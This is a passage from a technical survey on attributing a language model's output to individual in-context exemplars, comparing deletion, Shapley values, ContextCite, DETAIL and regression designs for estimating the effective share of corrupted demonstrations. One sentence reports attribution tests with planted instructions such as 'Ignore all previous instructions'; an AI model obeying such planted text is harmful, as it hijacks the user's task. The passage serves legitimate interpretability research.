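The simplest compares averages. The experimenter draws random subsets and subtracts the average log-odds of those without exemplar *i* from the average of those with it. A second method fits a linear model to the same runs:

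*L*(subset) ≈ *c*₀ + sum of *c*ᵢ over the exemplars in the subset

The coefficient *c*ᵢ is then the exemplar's score. The third method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the exemplars one at a time, records how much each one changes the log-odds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For *M* exemplars, this gives

*φ*ᵢ = sum over subsets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*L*(*S* with *i*) − *L*(*S*)]

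where |*S*| is the number of exemplars in the subset. *DemoShapley* (2024) applies this idea to demonstrations, with a variant that gives small subsets more weight. If the aim is to measure the weights in an existing prompt, the exemplars in each subset should stay in their original order. Otherwise the score mixes an exemplar's influence with the effect of moving it.

| Method | Model runs for one query and 32 exemplars | Question it answers |
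|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 33 | How far do the log-odds fall without this exemplar? |
| Swap | 33 | How far do they fall if this exemplar is corrupted? |
| Subset averages | Often hundreds | How much does it help in a typical subset? |
| Linear fit | At least 33, or fewer if most exemplars have no effect | Which fixed contributions best predict the log-odds? |
| Shapley values | 4.3 billion for exact values, or about 31 for each sampled order | How much of the total change belongs to it? |

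A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a prompt has three exemplars, A, B and C. A and B are near-copies, so either one alone raises the log-odds by 2 nats, and adding the other raises them no further. C adds 1 nat whatever else is present.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| A, B, or both | 2 |
| C with A, B, or both | 3 |

Like the duplicates discussed earlier, A and B look useless when deleted one at a time. Each scores 0, while C scores 1.

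The Shapley value averages what an exemplar adds over all possible orders. A adds 2 nats in the half where it comes before B and nothing in the half where it comes after, so its value is 1 nat. B and C also have values of 1 nat. The three values add up to 3 nats, the full change in the log-odds.

Averaging over all eight subsets gives the same scores as Shapley values here. The linear fit does too, but its constant of 0.5 makes it predict 3.5 nats for the full prompt instead of 3. If there were a third copy of A, each copy would have a Shapley value of 0.67 but a subset-average score of 0.5, and the three subset-average scores would add up to 1.5 nats instead of 2.

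### Average usefulness on a validation set

Two groups independently applied subset methods to demonstrations at about the same time. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, scored each example by the average accuracy of random prompts that contained it. Choosing demonstrations from the high-scoring examples raised average accuracy by 7.7% across five tasks and two models. Scoring the examples with a linear fit instead raised it by 6.3%.

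Nguyen and Wong's *In-context Example Selection with Influences* covers more models and tasks. It defines the influence of example *j* as

(average accuracy of prompts with *j*) − (average accuracy of prompts without *j*)

Accuracy was measured on 200 validation questions, and the examples came from a pool of 400. Each prompt held as many examples as would fit, up to 52, and each example appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. With 40 examples per prompt, 30 appearances per example would take 300 prompts, or 60,000 model runs at 200 questions per prompt. The linear variant's predictions correlated strongly with the results for subsets left out of the fit.

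The paper reports 72 combinations of nine tasks and eight models but lists only seven models, which would make 63. To test the scores, Nguyen and Wong built some prompts from the top-scoring fifth of the examples and others from the bottom fifth. The largest gap in test accuracy was 16.3 points, for LLaMA-13B on a set of science questions, but the median of the 36 published gaps is about 2 points. In six cases the bottom fifth did better, once by 8.4 points.

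Some of the examples with the lowest influence scores were clearly faulty. One paired the question of whether "tea" has the same sense in "buy some tea" and "Would you like some tea?" with the wrong answer, "false". Its influence was −0.007, so prompts containing it were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate.

These scores measure an exemplar's average usefulness, not its weight on one query. An exemplar that decides the answer to one validation question and affects no others would change accuracy by only half a point. The mislabelled near-copy in the earlier kernel example could therefore score close to zero even though it has 59% of the influence on one query.

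Fixing the prompt size causes another problem, because including one exemplar means leaving out another. If every exemplar appears equally often, the scores add up to zero. For A, B and C, prompts with two exemplars give A and B a score of −0.5 each and C a score of +1. A and B help the model, but their scores are negative because they help less than the alternatives. To estimate weights, an experimenter would have to vary the subset size and record the log-odds on one query instead of average accuracy.

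### Random removal of context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the linear fit to context of any kind, and several newer methods build on their work or compare themselves with it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a response from the full context and divide the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove parts at random, keeping each with a probability of one half.
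3. Compute the log-odds of the original response from what remains.
4. Repeat, then fit a linear model to the results. The coefficients are the scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many small ones to exactly zero. This lets the method work with fewer runs than there are parts. In one example, it needed 32 runs for 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of parts that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of parts.

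With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or beat scores from deletion, attention, gradients and text similarity on three sets of question-answering and summarisation tasks. Averaged attention came close with Llama 3 8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. In tests with planted instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions", the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

Influence may be harder to measure in a prompt with corrupted demonstrations than in one with a planted instruction. The instruction is a single part with a large effect, whereas 32 film reviews may each have a small one. LASSO could set many of those small effects to zero and give too much weight to the few that remain. Ordinary regression avoids this but needs at least as many runs as unknowns. Random removal also leaves only about 16 of the 32 exemplars in a typical run, so the coefficients may describe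 a shorter prompt rather than the full one.

The linear fit can also fail when several parts contain the same information. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues recommend leaving some runs out of the fit and checking how well the model predicts them. For the A, B and C prompt, this check would show errors of 0.5 nats.

Scoring a response this way takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, although the runs can happen in parallel. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates deletion scores with less compute, for example by using a smaller model in place of the one under study, but smaller models gave less faithful scores.

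### Shapley values from a stand-in

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated runs by calculating Shapley values for a simpler predictor. For each word-piece in the response, the method finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar. Each of these neighbours counts as a vote for the word-piece that came next in the context, and the Shapley values divide the credit for a correct vote among the neighbours. Calculating exact values for this predictor takes work that grows at most with the square of the context length, instead of doubling with every added part.

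| Test | *TokenShapley* | *ContextCite*, 8 runs | *ContextCite*, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stored value, Llama 3 8B (% correct) | 100 | 82.8 | 100 |
| Finding the source of an answer (F1 score) | 0.417 | 0.329 | 0.405 |
| Drop in log-probability after removal, Llama 3 8B | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

The first two tests check whether a method finds the passage that contains the answer. Only the last measures influence on the language model, because it removes the highest-scoring sentences and records how much less likely the original response becomes. TokenShapley did worse than 64 random removals on that test, as one would expect of values that describe a stand-in. It would probably also be a poor guide to flipped labels. It gives a context label positive credit only if the label matches the model's answer, so it could not detect a demonstration that works as a contrast.

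### Estimating all the deletions at once

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the deletion effects of all the parts of a prompt together. They give each part a setting that runs from 0, where it is fully present, to 1, where no later text can attend to it. The effect of moving one setting from 0 to 1 is approximately

first derivative + ½ × second derivative + higher-order terms

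One backward pass through the model gives the first derivative for every part. Computing the second derivatives exactly would take a separate calculation for each part, so the method estimates them with random numbers. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives and *g* a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of *g*ᵢ × (*Hg*)ᵢ is the second derivative for part *i*. One list gives a rough estimate for every part, and averaging over several lists makes the estimates more accurate. The published method uses complex random numbers and extends the idea to higher-order terms.

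The number of evaluations depends on the permitted error but not on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of evaluations, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. Each evaluation requires access to the model's internals, and it takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes derivatives.

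So far, the evidence that this works on language models is limited. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with 12 passages on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They calculated the exact effect of the passage that contained the answer and estimated the effects of only the other 11. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 passages directly might have been faster.

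Masking an exemplar instead of deleting it also leaves the other exemplars at their original positions, which avoids one side effect of deletion. Masking still changes the label balance, and near-copies still hide each other's influence.

### Replacing the model with a regression

*DETAIL* (2024) needs only one run of the model. It records the internal state of a middle layer just before each demonstration's label and fits a regression that predicts the labels from these states. The regression has an exact solution, so a formula gives the effect of slightly increasing one demonstration's weight. In the experiments, letters such as "A" and "B" replaced the label words, so the models had to learn the labels from the demonstrations.

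Accuracy fell faster when the study corrupted the labels of high-scoring demonstrations than when it corrupted those of low-scoring ones, and the same was true when it removed the demonstrations. In another test, the study removed half of 20 demonstrations. Vicuna-7B's accuracy on film reviews was 60.7% after the lowest scorers were removed, compared with 46.9% after random removal. Using Vicuna-7B's scores to choose demonstrations for GPT-3.5 raised accuracy by an average of 17.9 points over random choice.

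*DETAIL* flipped 4 labels in each set of 20 demonstrations, then tried to find them by ranking the demonstrations by their influence on their own prediction. This found the wrong labels much faster than checking at random. Deletion scores did about as badly as random checking and took roughly ten times as long. Deletion may still measure influence well, because each set had a single query, and a wrong label that hardly affects that query should get a low score.

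*TICDA* applies a similar regression to models that make predictions from tables of data. Let *z*ᵢ be the model's internal state for demonstration *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be the residual, meaning the regression's prediction minus the given label. The influence of demonstration *i* on query *q* is

(*z*_q · *G*⁻¹*z*ᵢ) × (*r*_q · *r*ᵢ)

where *G* is a matrix built from all the states and a penalty that keeps the regression stable. When the demonstration serves as its own query, this becomes

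self-influence = leverage × squared residual

Leverage, *z*ᵢ · *G*⁻¹*z*ᵢ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a demonstration's own label affects the regression's prediction for it. Suppose the regression predicts 0.8 for the first of two classes and 0.2 for the second. If the label is the first class, the squared residual is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Flipping the label to the second class raises it to 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. With equal leverage, the demonstration scores 16 times as high with the flipped label.

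In tests on 38 datasets with 20% of the labels corrupted, a randomly chosen corrupted row ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 88% of the time with one table model and 89% with another. Chance would give 50%. The calculation took under three seconds, compared with minutes or more for methods that run the model repeatedly. DETAIL's score reached 47% and 37% on the same tests. *TICDA* attributes the difference to the stabilising penalty, which DETAIL counts as part of every demonstration's own error.

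These results may not carry over to language prompts. The table models had up to 4,096 demonstrations and at most a few hundred dimensions in their internal states, so the average leverage was low. A language model may have 20 demonstrations and 4,096 dimensions, which pushes leverage toward 1. The formula then poorly estimates the effect of deleting a demonstration. The exact effect on that demonstration's own error is 1.2 times the score at a leverage of 0.1, but 55 times the score at 0.9.

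The first factor in the query formula, *z*_q · *G*⁻¹*z*ᵢ, is closer to an exemplar weight than the whole score is. The regression's prediction for the query is the sum of the labels, each multiplied by its own value of this factor. The second factor depends on whether the labels fit the regression, so it adds information about errors, which a weight should not include. However, the first factor can be negative, and its values need not sum to 1.

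*Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate small model, RoBERTa, to score a pool of examples in which 20% of the labels were flipped. Combining these scores with text similarity improved accuracy. But the scores reflect what RoBERTa learned in training, not how the larger model used its prompt.

### Turning scores into weights

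None of these methods produces the weights *w*ᵢ directly, so anyone who reports weights has to state the rule used to convert the scores. In the earlier example with one negative effect, the corrupted exemplar's share was −20%, 0% or 14%, depending on the rule.

The choice of method limits which rules can be used. Shapley values add up to the difference between the log-odds with all the exemplars and with none, so dividing by their total makes sense if none of them is negative. Scores from prompts of a fixed size add up to zero, so they can't be divided by their total. In the A, B and C prompt, deletion scores give A a weight of 0% and Shapley values give it 33%, even though both come from the same table of log-odds.

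Taking absolute values best suits the definition of the effective share, but it also gives weight to sampling error. Suppose 4 of 32 exemplars each have a true effect of 1 nat and the other 28 have none. If estimating from random subsets gives each of those 28 an error of 0.1 nats, positive or negative, absolute values assign them 2.8/6.8, or 41%, of the total weight. Setting negative scores to zero lowers this to about 26% if half of the errors are negative, but it would also remove the weight of any exemplar whose true effect is negative.

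## Estimating the effective share of a whole prompt

Qiu and colleagues define the effective share *m* but propose no way to estimate it. Three methods for estimating it follow from their definition and standard statistics. All three methods are new, and so are the calculations unless a source is named. Each method has to assume something about how influence affects answers, because the weights cannot be separated from the response curve using an accuracy curve alone.

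### Corrupting exemplars at random

An experimenter can corrupt a different random set of exemplars in each run and use a regression to work out how much each one matters. The assumption is that corrupting exemplar *i* lowers the log-odds of the right answer by a fixed amount *d*ᵢ, whatever the state of the others:

*L* = *a* − sum of *d*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if exemplar *i* is corrupted and 0 if it is clean, and *a* is the log-odds for the fully clean prompt. In the extended formula, *d*ᵢ equals Λ*w*ᵢ(1 − *s*). If the corruption is equally misleading in every exemplar, Λ and 1 − *s* cancel on division, which leaves

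*m* = sum of *d*ᵢ over the corrupted exemplars / sum of all *d*ᵢ

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a clean and a corrupted version of every exemplar.
2. For each run, toss a coin for each exemplar to choose the version, and keep the order fixed.
3. Record the log-odds of the right answer to the same query.
4. Fit the regression, divide each coefficient by the total, and add up the weights of the exemplars that are corrupted in the prompt under study.

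Suppose a prompt has eight exemplars, corruption means flipping a label, and the regression gives *a* = 3 nats and these coefficients:

| Exemplar | Coefficient *d*ᵢ (nats) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 32.5% |

The coefficients add up to 4 nats. If exemplars 7 and 8 are corrupted, the nominal ratio is 25% and the effective share is 2.1/4.0, or 52.5%. If exemplars 1, 2 and 3 are corrupted instead, the nominal ratio rises to 37.5% but the effective share is only 17.5%. For flipped labels, the 4-nat total equals 2Λ, so Λ is 2 nats and the prior *b* is 1.

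In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) used nearly the same regression on a counting task. They showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They regressed the difference between the two answers' scores on the letter at each position, coded +1 for one target, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. Correct counting gives every position the same coefficient.

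When the models answered directly, the coefficients had a small peak at the start, stayed low through most of the sequence and rose steeply at the end. When the models reasoned in writing first, the coefficients were nearly equal across positions. They were also larger overall, partly because the models answered more decisively. Xue and colleagues therefore compare the shapes of the profiles rather than their heights. The formula for *m* removes differences in height by dividing by the total.

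#### Sampling error

If σ is the typical size of the regression's errors, each coefficient has a standard error of about 2σ/√*N* after *N* balanced runs. With σ = 0.4 nats and 64 runs, the standard error is 0.1 nats. The effective share of exemplars 7 and 8 would then have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

The log-odds for a given prompt hardly vary from run to run, so most of σ comes from non-additive effects. Eight exemplars have only 256 patterns of clean and corrupted versions, and running all of them removes the sampling error. With 32 exemplars there are 4.3 billion patterns, so only a sample can be run. With the same σ, the same total of 4 nats and 256 runs, a typical exemplar has a weight of 3% with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and a group of eight has a share of 25% with a standard error of about 3 points. The relative error is therefore smaller for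 the group's share than for a single exemplar's weight.

#### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient means that corrupting the exemplar made the right answer more likely. If it is within about two standard errors of zero, chance may explain it. In the example, a coefficient of −0.3 for exemplar 4 would be three standard errors below zero, so the exemplar probably works as a contrast. Exemplars 7 and 8 would then account for 62% of the net total of 3.4 nats, but still 52.5% of the total of the absolute values. If many coefficients are clearly negative, a share is probably the wrong summary.

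An estimate that uses several queries should convert influence to weights for each query before averaging. If signed influence were averaged first, an exemplar that adds 1 nat on one query and subtracts 1 nat on another would score zero, although it affects both. *TICDA* does average signed influence over a set of queries, which suits its purpose of finding table rows worth removing.

#### Interactions

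Comparing the prompts with no corruption and full corruption tests whether the exemplars' effects are additive. In the example, the log-odds of the two prompts should differ by 4 nats, the sum of the coefficients. If the measured difference is 6 nats, the effects are not additive. Using a fair coin to decide whether to corrupt each exemplar produces prompts that are about half corrupted, and the coefficients describe those prompts best. To study prompts with around 25% corruption, the experimenter should corrupt each exemplar with a probability of 25%, which raises the standard errors by about 15%.

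The estimate fails more seriously when corruption changes an exemplar's weight. Suppose eight exemplars are otherwise alike, but a corrupted one has three times the weight of a clean one. The regression gives all eight the same coefficient, so it estimates the share of a single corrupted exemplar as 12.5%, when the true share is 3/10, or 30%. The warning sign is a bend in the average log-odds as the number of corrupted exemplars rises. In this example, the first corrupted exemplar accounts for 30% of the total fall and the last for less than 5%. A bend can have other causes, though, so it is evidence that the estimate is unreliable but not enough to correct it.

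### Fitting a formula for the weights

The regression has one unknown for every exemplar. A formula can replace these with two, a recency discount *γ* and a similarity sharpness *β*:

*w*ᵢ is proportional to *γ*^(*M* − *i*) × exp(*β* × similarity of exemplar *i* to the query)

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. The table gives the weights for four exemplars with *γ* = 0.8 and *β* = 2.

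| Exemplar | Similarity to query | Weight, discount only | Weight, similarity only | Weight, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 17% | 47% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 22% | 14% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 27% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 34% | 17% | 26% |

If exemplar 1 is corrupted, its effective share is 17%, 47% or 36%, depending on which parts of the formula apply. To choose between these using data from flipped labels, the experimenter substitutes the formula into *b* + Λ(1 − 2*m*) and finds the values of *b*, Λ, *γ* and *β* that best match the measured log-odds. This assumes that the true weights have roughly the shape the formula gives them. A good fit is weak evidence for that assumption, because different shapes can match the same data. A better test is to fit the formula to some placements, such as random and head, and use it to predict the log-odds for others, such as middle and tail.

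#### The shape of the position curve

A discount below 1 can describe only recency. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a single number that covers both recency and primacy. Earlier evidence fades exponentially when the number is positive, later evidence counts for less when it is negative, and all evidence counts equally when it is zero. A value of 0.128 corresponds to *γ* = 0.88, and −0.128 gives the same curve in reverse, with the most weight on the first exemplar.

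They fitted this number and several others to the model's choices in a guessing game. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, and the others did so half the time. The model tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one.

If the weights rise or fall steadily along the prompt, then for a given number of corrupted exemplars, the effective share for middle placement must lie between the shares for head and tail placement. Accuracy for middle placement should therefore also lie between the other two, which can be checked without fitting the weights. In the placement results of Qiu and colleagues for the three most sensitive models, it does so in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting one tie, compared with about 4 if the order were random.

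The largest exception to a steady rise or fall across placements is Llama 2 7B with 24 edited exemplars, which scored 2.7 points lower with middle placement than with tail placement. Assuming a steady trend is a fair starting point for predicting the order of the placements, but not the size of the effects in every model.

#### What fitted models have achieved

Bigelow and colleagues show that a short formula can predict a model's behaviour well. The full version has four fitted numbers and includes a term for steering, which means pushing the model's internal state toward a chosen behaviour. Besides the 0.96 correlation in the flipped-label task, its held-out predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities in five tasks about adopting a personality. It also predicted how many demonstrations Llama 3.1 8B would need to switch to the new personality, with a correlation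 of 0.97.

The held-out data covered new steering strengths but no new tasks or prompt lengths, so the test was fairly easy. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual results, but *m* is defined for one prompt and one query. The formula also does not estimate *m*, which was 100% in every flipped prompt.

In *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023) choose a weight for each exemplar. One version of their method, weighted in-context learning (WICL), multiplies the attention to each exemplar by its weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if four exemplars get 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the attention, weights of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 change these shares to 13%, 21%, 32% and 34%.

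To choose the multipliers without extra labelled data, Yang and colleagues hide each exemplar's label in turn and record the probability the model assigns to it given the rest of the prompt. The average log-probability is the score for that set of multipliers. Across 50 random sets, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the task. In a version that scales the keys instead of the attention, searching for a high score raised a 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 72.8% to 75.1% with eight exemplars, and from 73.0% to 77.3% with 16. They call the chosen multipliers near-optimal, though about a fifth of random sets did better in their test.

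The experiment is good evidence that an exemplar's weight affects the answer. With four exemplars, the best multipliers tried on film reviews beat the worst by 40 points in the largest model. But a multiplier is not an estimate of *w*ᵢ. If a model gives too much weight to the last exemplar, the best multiplier for that exemplar is below 1. The search tended to give the highest multipliers to exemplars at the start of the prompt, which may mean that the model gave them too little weight.

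### Comparing an arrangement with random placement

The equivalent ratio of an arrangement is the nominal ratio at which randomly placed corruption would lower accuracy by the same amount. To estimate it, the experimenter measures accuracy at several nominal ratios with random placement, interpolates linearly between the points, and finds the ratio at which this curve matches the arrangement's accuracy. This method doesn't require log-odds, so it works with published accuracy tables.

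This is justified because *m* equals *ρ* on average under random placement, provided that corruption does not change an exemplar's weight. If edited exemplars had three times the normal weight wherever they appeared, the change would affect both the random curve and the arrangement, so comparing them would not reveal it. The equivalent ratio therefore estimates only the effect of placement.

In the placement experiment of Qiu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scored 98.5%, 94.7%, 88.2% and 72.9% with 8, 16, 24 and 28 of the 32 exemplars edited at random. With the last 16 edited, it scored 92.3%. That lies between the random scores at 50% and 75%, so the equivalent ratio is

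50% + 25% × (94.7 − 92.3) / (94.7 − 88.2) = 59%

The 16 edits at the end did about as much damage as 19 random ones. With the last 24 edited, the model scored 77.5%, and the same calculation gives 84%.

The random curve from the main experiment is at 80.3% for a ratio of 75% and 56.9% for a ratio of 100%. On this curve, the result for the last 24 is 78%. The table gives both readings for six arrangements, and each pair of neighbouring rows together covers the whole prompt.

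| Edited exemplars | Accuracy (%) | Equivalent ratio, placement curve | Equivalent ratio, main curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 98.8 | 20% | 20% |
| Last 24 | 77.5 | 84% | 78% |
| First 16 | 95.2 | 47% | 49% |
| Last 16 | 92.3 | 59% | 55% |
| First 24 | 81.1 | 81% | 74% |
| Last 8 | 97.4 | 32% | 33% |

If each position had a fixed weight and the readings were exact, each pair would add up to 100%. The sums are 104%, 106% and 113% on the placement curve, and 98%, 103% and 107% on the main curve. These are close enough to 100% to suggest that the readings are informative, but errors of 5 to 10 points are clearly possible.

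The readings also allow a small test of the formula approach. A constant discount that gives the last 16 exemplars 59% of the weight has *γ* = 0.978. It implies shares of 32% for the last 8 and 81% for the last 24, which agree well with the table. But it implies 91% for the last 28, where the equivalent ratio is about 99%, and 68% for the first 24, where the table gives 74% to 81%. The discount underestimates the damage when a large block of exemplars is edited.

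#### Bias from a curved response

If accuracy is a curved function of *m*, variation in *m* between random placements biases the equivalent ratio. Suppose accuracy is 100 − 60*m*², with *m* as a fraction. An arrangement with *m* fixed at 50% scores 85.0%, but random placement at a ratio of 50% averages 83.7% if *m* has a standard deviation of 15 points.

The arrangement therefore has an equivalent ratio of 48%, which makes it look slightly less harmful than it is. Where the damage levels off, the bias instead makes an arrangement look more harmful than it is. The bias is small here but would be larger with more unequal weights. For Llama 2 7B, it would tend to push the sums in the table under 100%, so it cannot explain why most of them are over 100%.

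Reading the ratio from average log-odds instead of accuracy would remove this bias if the log-odds fall in a straight line as *m* rises.

#### Flat and irregular curves

The method fails where accuracy hardly changes. Between ratios of 0% and 25%, Llama 2 7B lost 1.5 points of accuracy, so an error of 0.3 points in accuracy shifts the equivalent ratio by 5 percentage points. Between 75% and 87.5% on the placement curve, the same error shifts it by a quarter of a percentage point. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy hardly changed in any arrangement, the method cannot determine the equivalent ratio.

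A score outside the range of the random curve also does not correspond to any effective share. For example, Qwen2.5 3B with the last 28 exemplars edited scored higher than it did at any ratio with random placement.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of placement is large enough to be clear despite these problems. If its random curve is completed with the main experiment's score at 100%, the equivalent ratio is about 90% for the first 24 exemplars and about 46% for the last 24, although the nominal ratio is 75% in both cases. The 46% figure could easily be off by 5 or 10 points because it falls on a flat part of the curve.

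### A recommended design

The regression should be the main method because it makes no assumption about the shape of the weights. The other two methods can serve as checks. A reasonable experiment would use 16 exemplars, eight for each of two labels, and 40 queries, 20 per label. Each query would be run with about 256 random patterns of corruption, the clean and fully corrupted prompts, and head, middle and tail placements at two or three ratios, for a total of roughly 11,000 short runs.

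**Log-probabilities.** The experimenter should record the probability of each label, not just the model's answer. If the model splits a label into several tokens, the label's probability is the product of the token probabilities. Gupta and colleagues warn against exponentiating the label probabilities before rescaling them to sum to 1. If "positive" has probability 0.02 and "negative" 0.005, dividing each by their sum gives 80% for "positive". Exponentiating first gives 50.4%, which hides nearly all of the model's preference.

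Qiu and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a model's raw scores are that large, rounding could obscure an exemplar's effect of 0.1 nats.

A model's preference for the more frequent label can distort the coefficients. Suppose each flip from "positive" to "negative" lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 0.1 nats for this reason alone. For a positive query, the coefficients of the positive exemplars are 0.1 too high and those of the negative exemplars 0.1 too low. For a negative query, the errors reverse. Averaging each exemplar's coefficients over equal numbers of positive and negative queries cancels the errors, but it gives an average weight rather than the weight for a single query.

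The weights are easier to measure on queries the model cannot answer unaided. A strong prior does not bias the weights, because the prior *b* drops out of the regression. But demonstrations matter more when the model has no other source for the answer, so their coefficients are larger. Suitable tasks could use invented label words or an unstated arithmetic rule, as in the experiments of Jiao and colleagues. Accuracy also changes visibly in such tasks, which makes the equivalent ratio readable.

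With several placements, some can be held out to test the fit. The coefficients from the random patterns predict the log-odds for the head, middle and tail prompts, which should be left out of the fit. If the predictions are off by much more than σ, fixed weights do not describe the model. Holding out random runs instead would be a weaker test, because they resemble the runs in the fit.

Xue and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning can greatly change how much weight each part of the prompt carries. An effective share measured on direct answers may therefore not apply to the same model when it reasons first, so the estimate should use the mode of answering it is meant to describe.

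### When only sampled answers are available

Some commercial models return only text. The experimenter then has to estimate each probability by asking repeatedly, and the log-odds have a standard error of

1 / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

where *n* is the number of answers and *p* the probability of the right one. With 100 answers and *p* = 0.9, that is 0.33 nats, more than the whole effect of exemplar 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the eight-exemplar example.

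It is more efficient to collect one answer for each of many random patterns and fit a logistic regression, which estimates changes in log-odds directly from right and wrong answers. If about 80% of answers are right, reaching a standard error of 0.1 nats per coefficient takes around 2,500 answers for a single query, compared with 64 runs in the earlier example with log-probabilities.

A formula with a few parameters is the better choice here because it needs less data. Guiomar and colleagues fitted theirs to choices alone, using 1,400 games for each model and condition. The equivalent ratio can still be used too, since it requires only accuracy.

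Sampling has other problems. Gupta and colleagues found that it is often unreliable for estimating probabilities, and note that a provider may reuse stored responses or adjust the randomness of the output. If the model always returns its most probable answer, repeating a prompt adds nothing, and only queries close to the tipping point are informative. Some interfaces return the scores of the 20 most probable tokens, including those for three of the models in *Counting on Thinking*. These scores are enough for the regression if both labels are among the 20.

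If a model reasons in writing before answering, the experimenter has to sample it repeatedly even when log-probabilities are available. The label's probability depends on the reasoning before it, and by then the model has often settled on an answer. The same prompt may give a label a probability of 0.99 after one chain of reasoning and 0.01 after another. The experimenter therefore has to average the probabilities over many chains before taking the log-odds.
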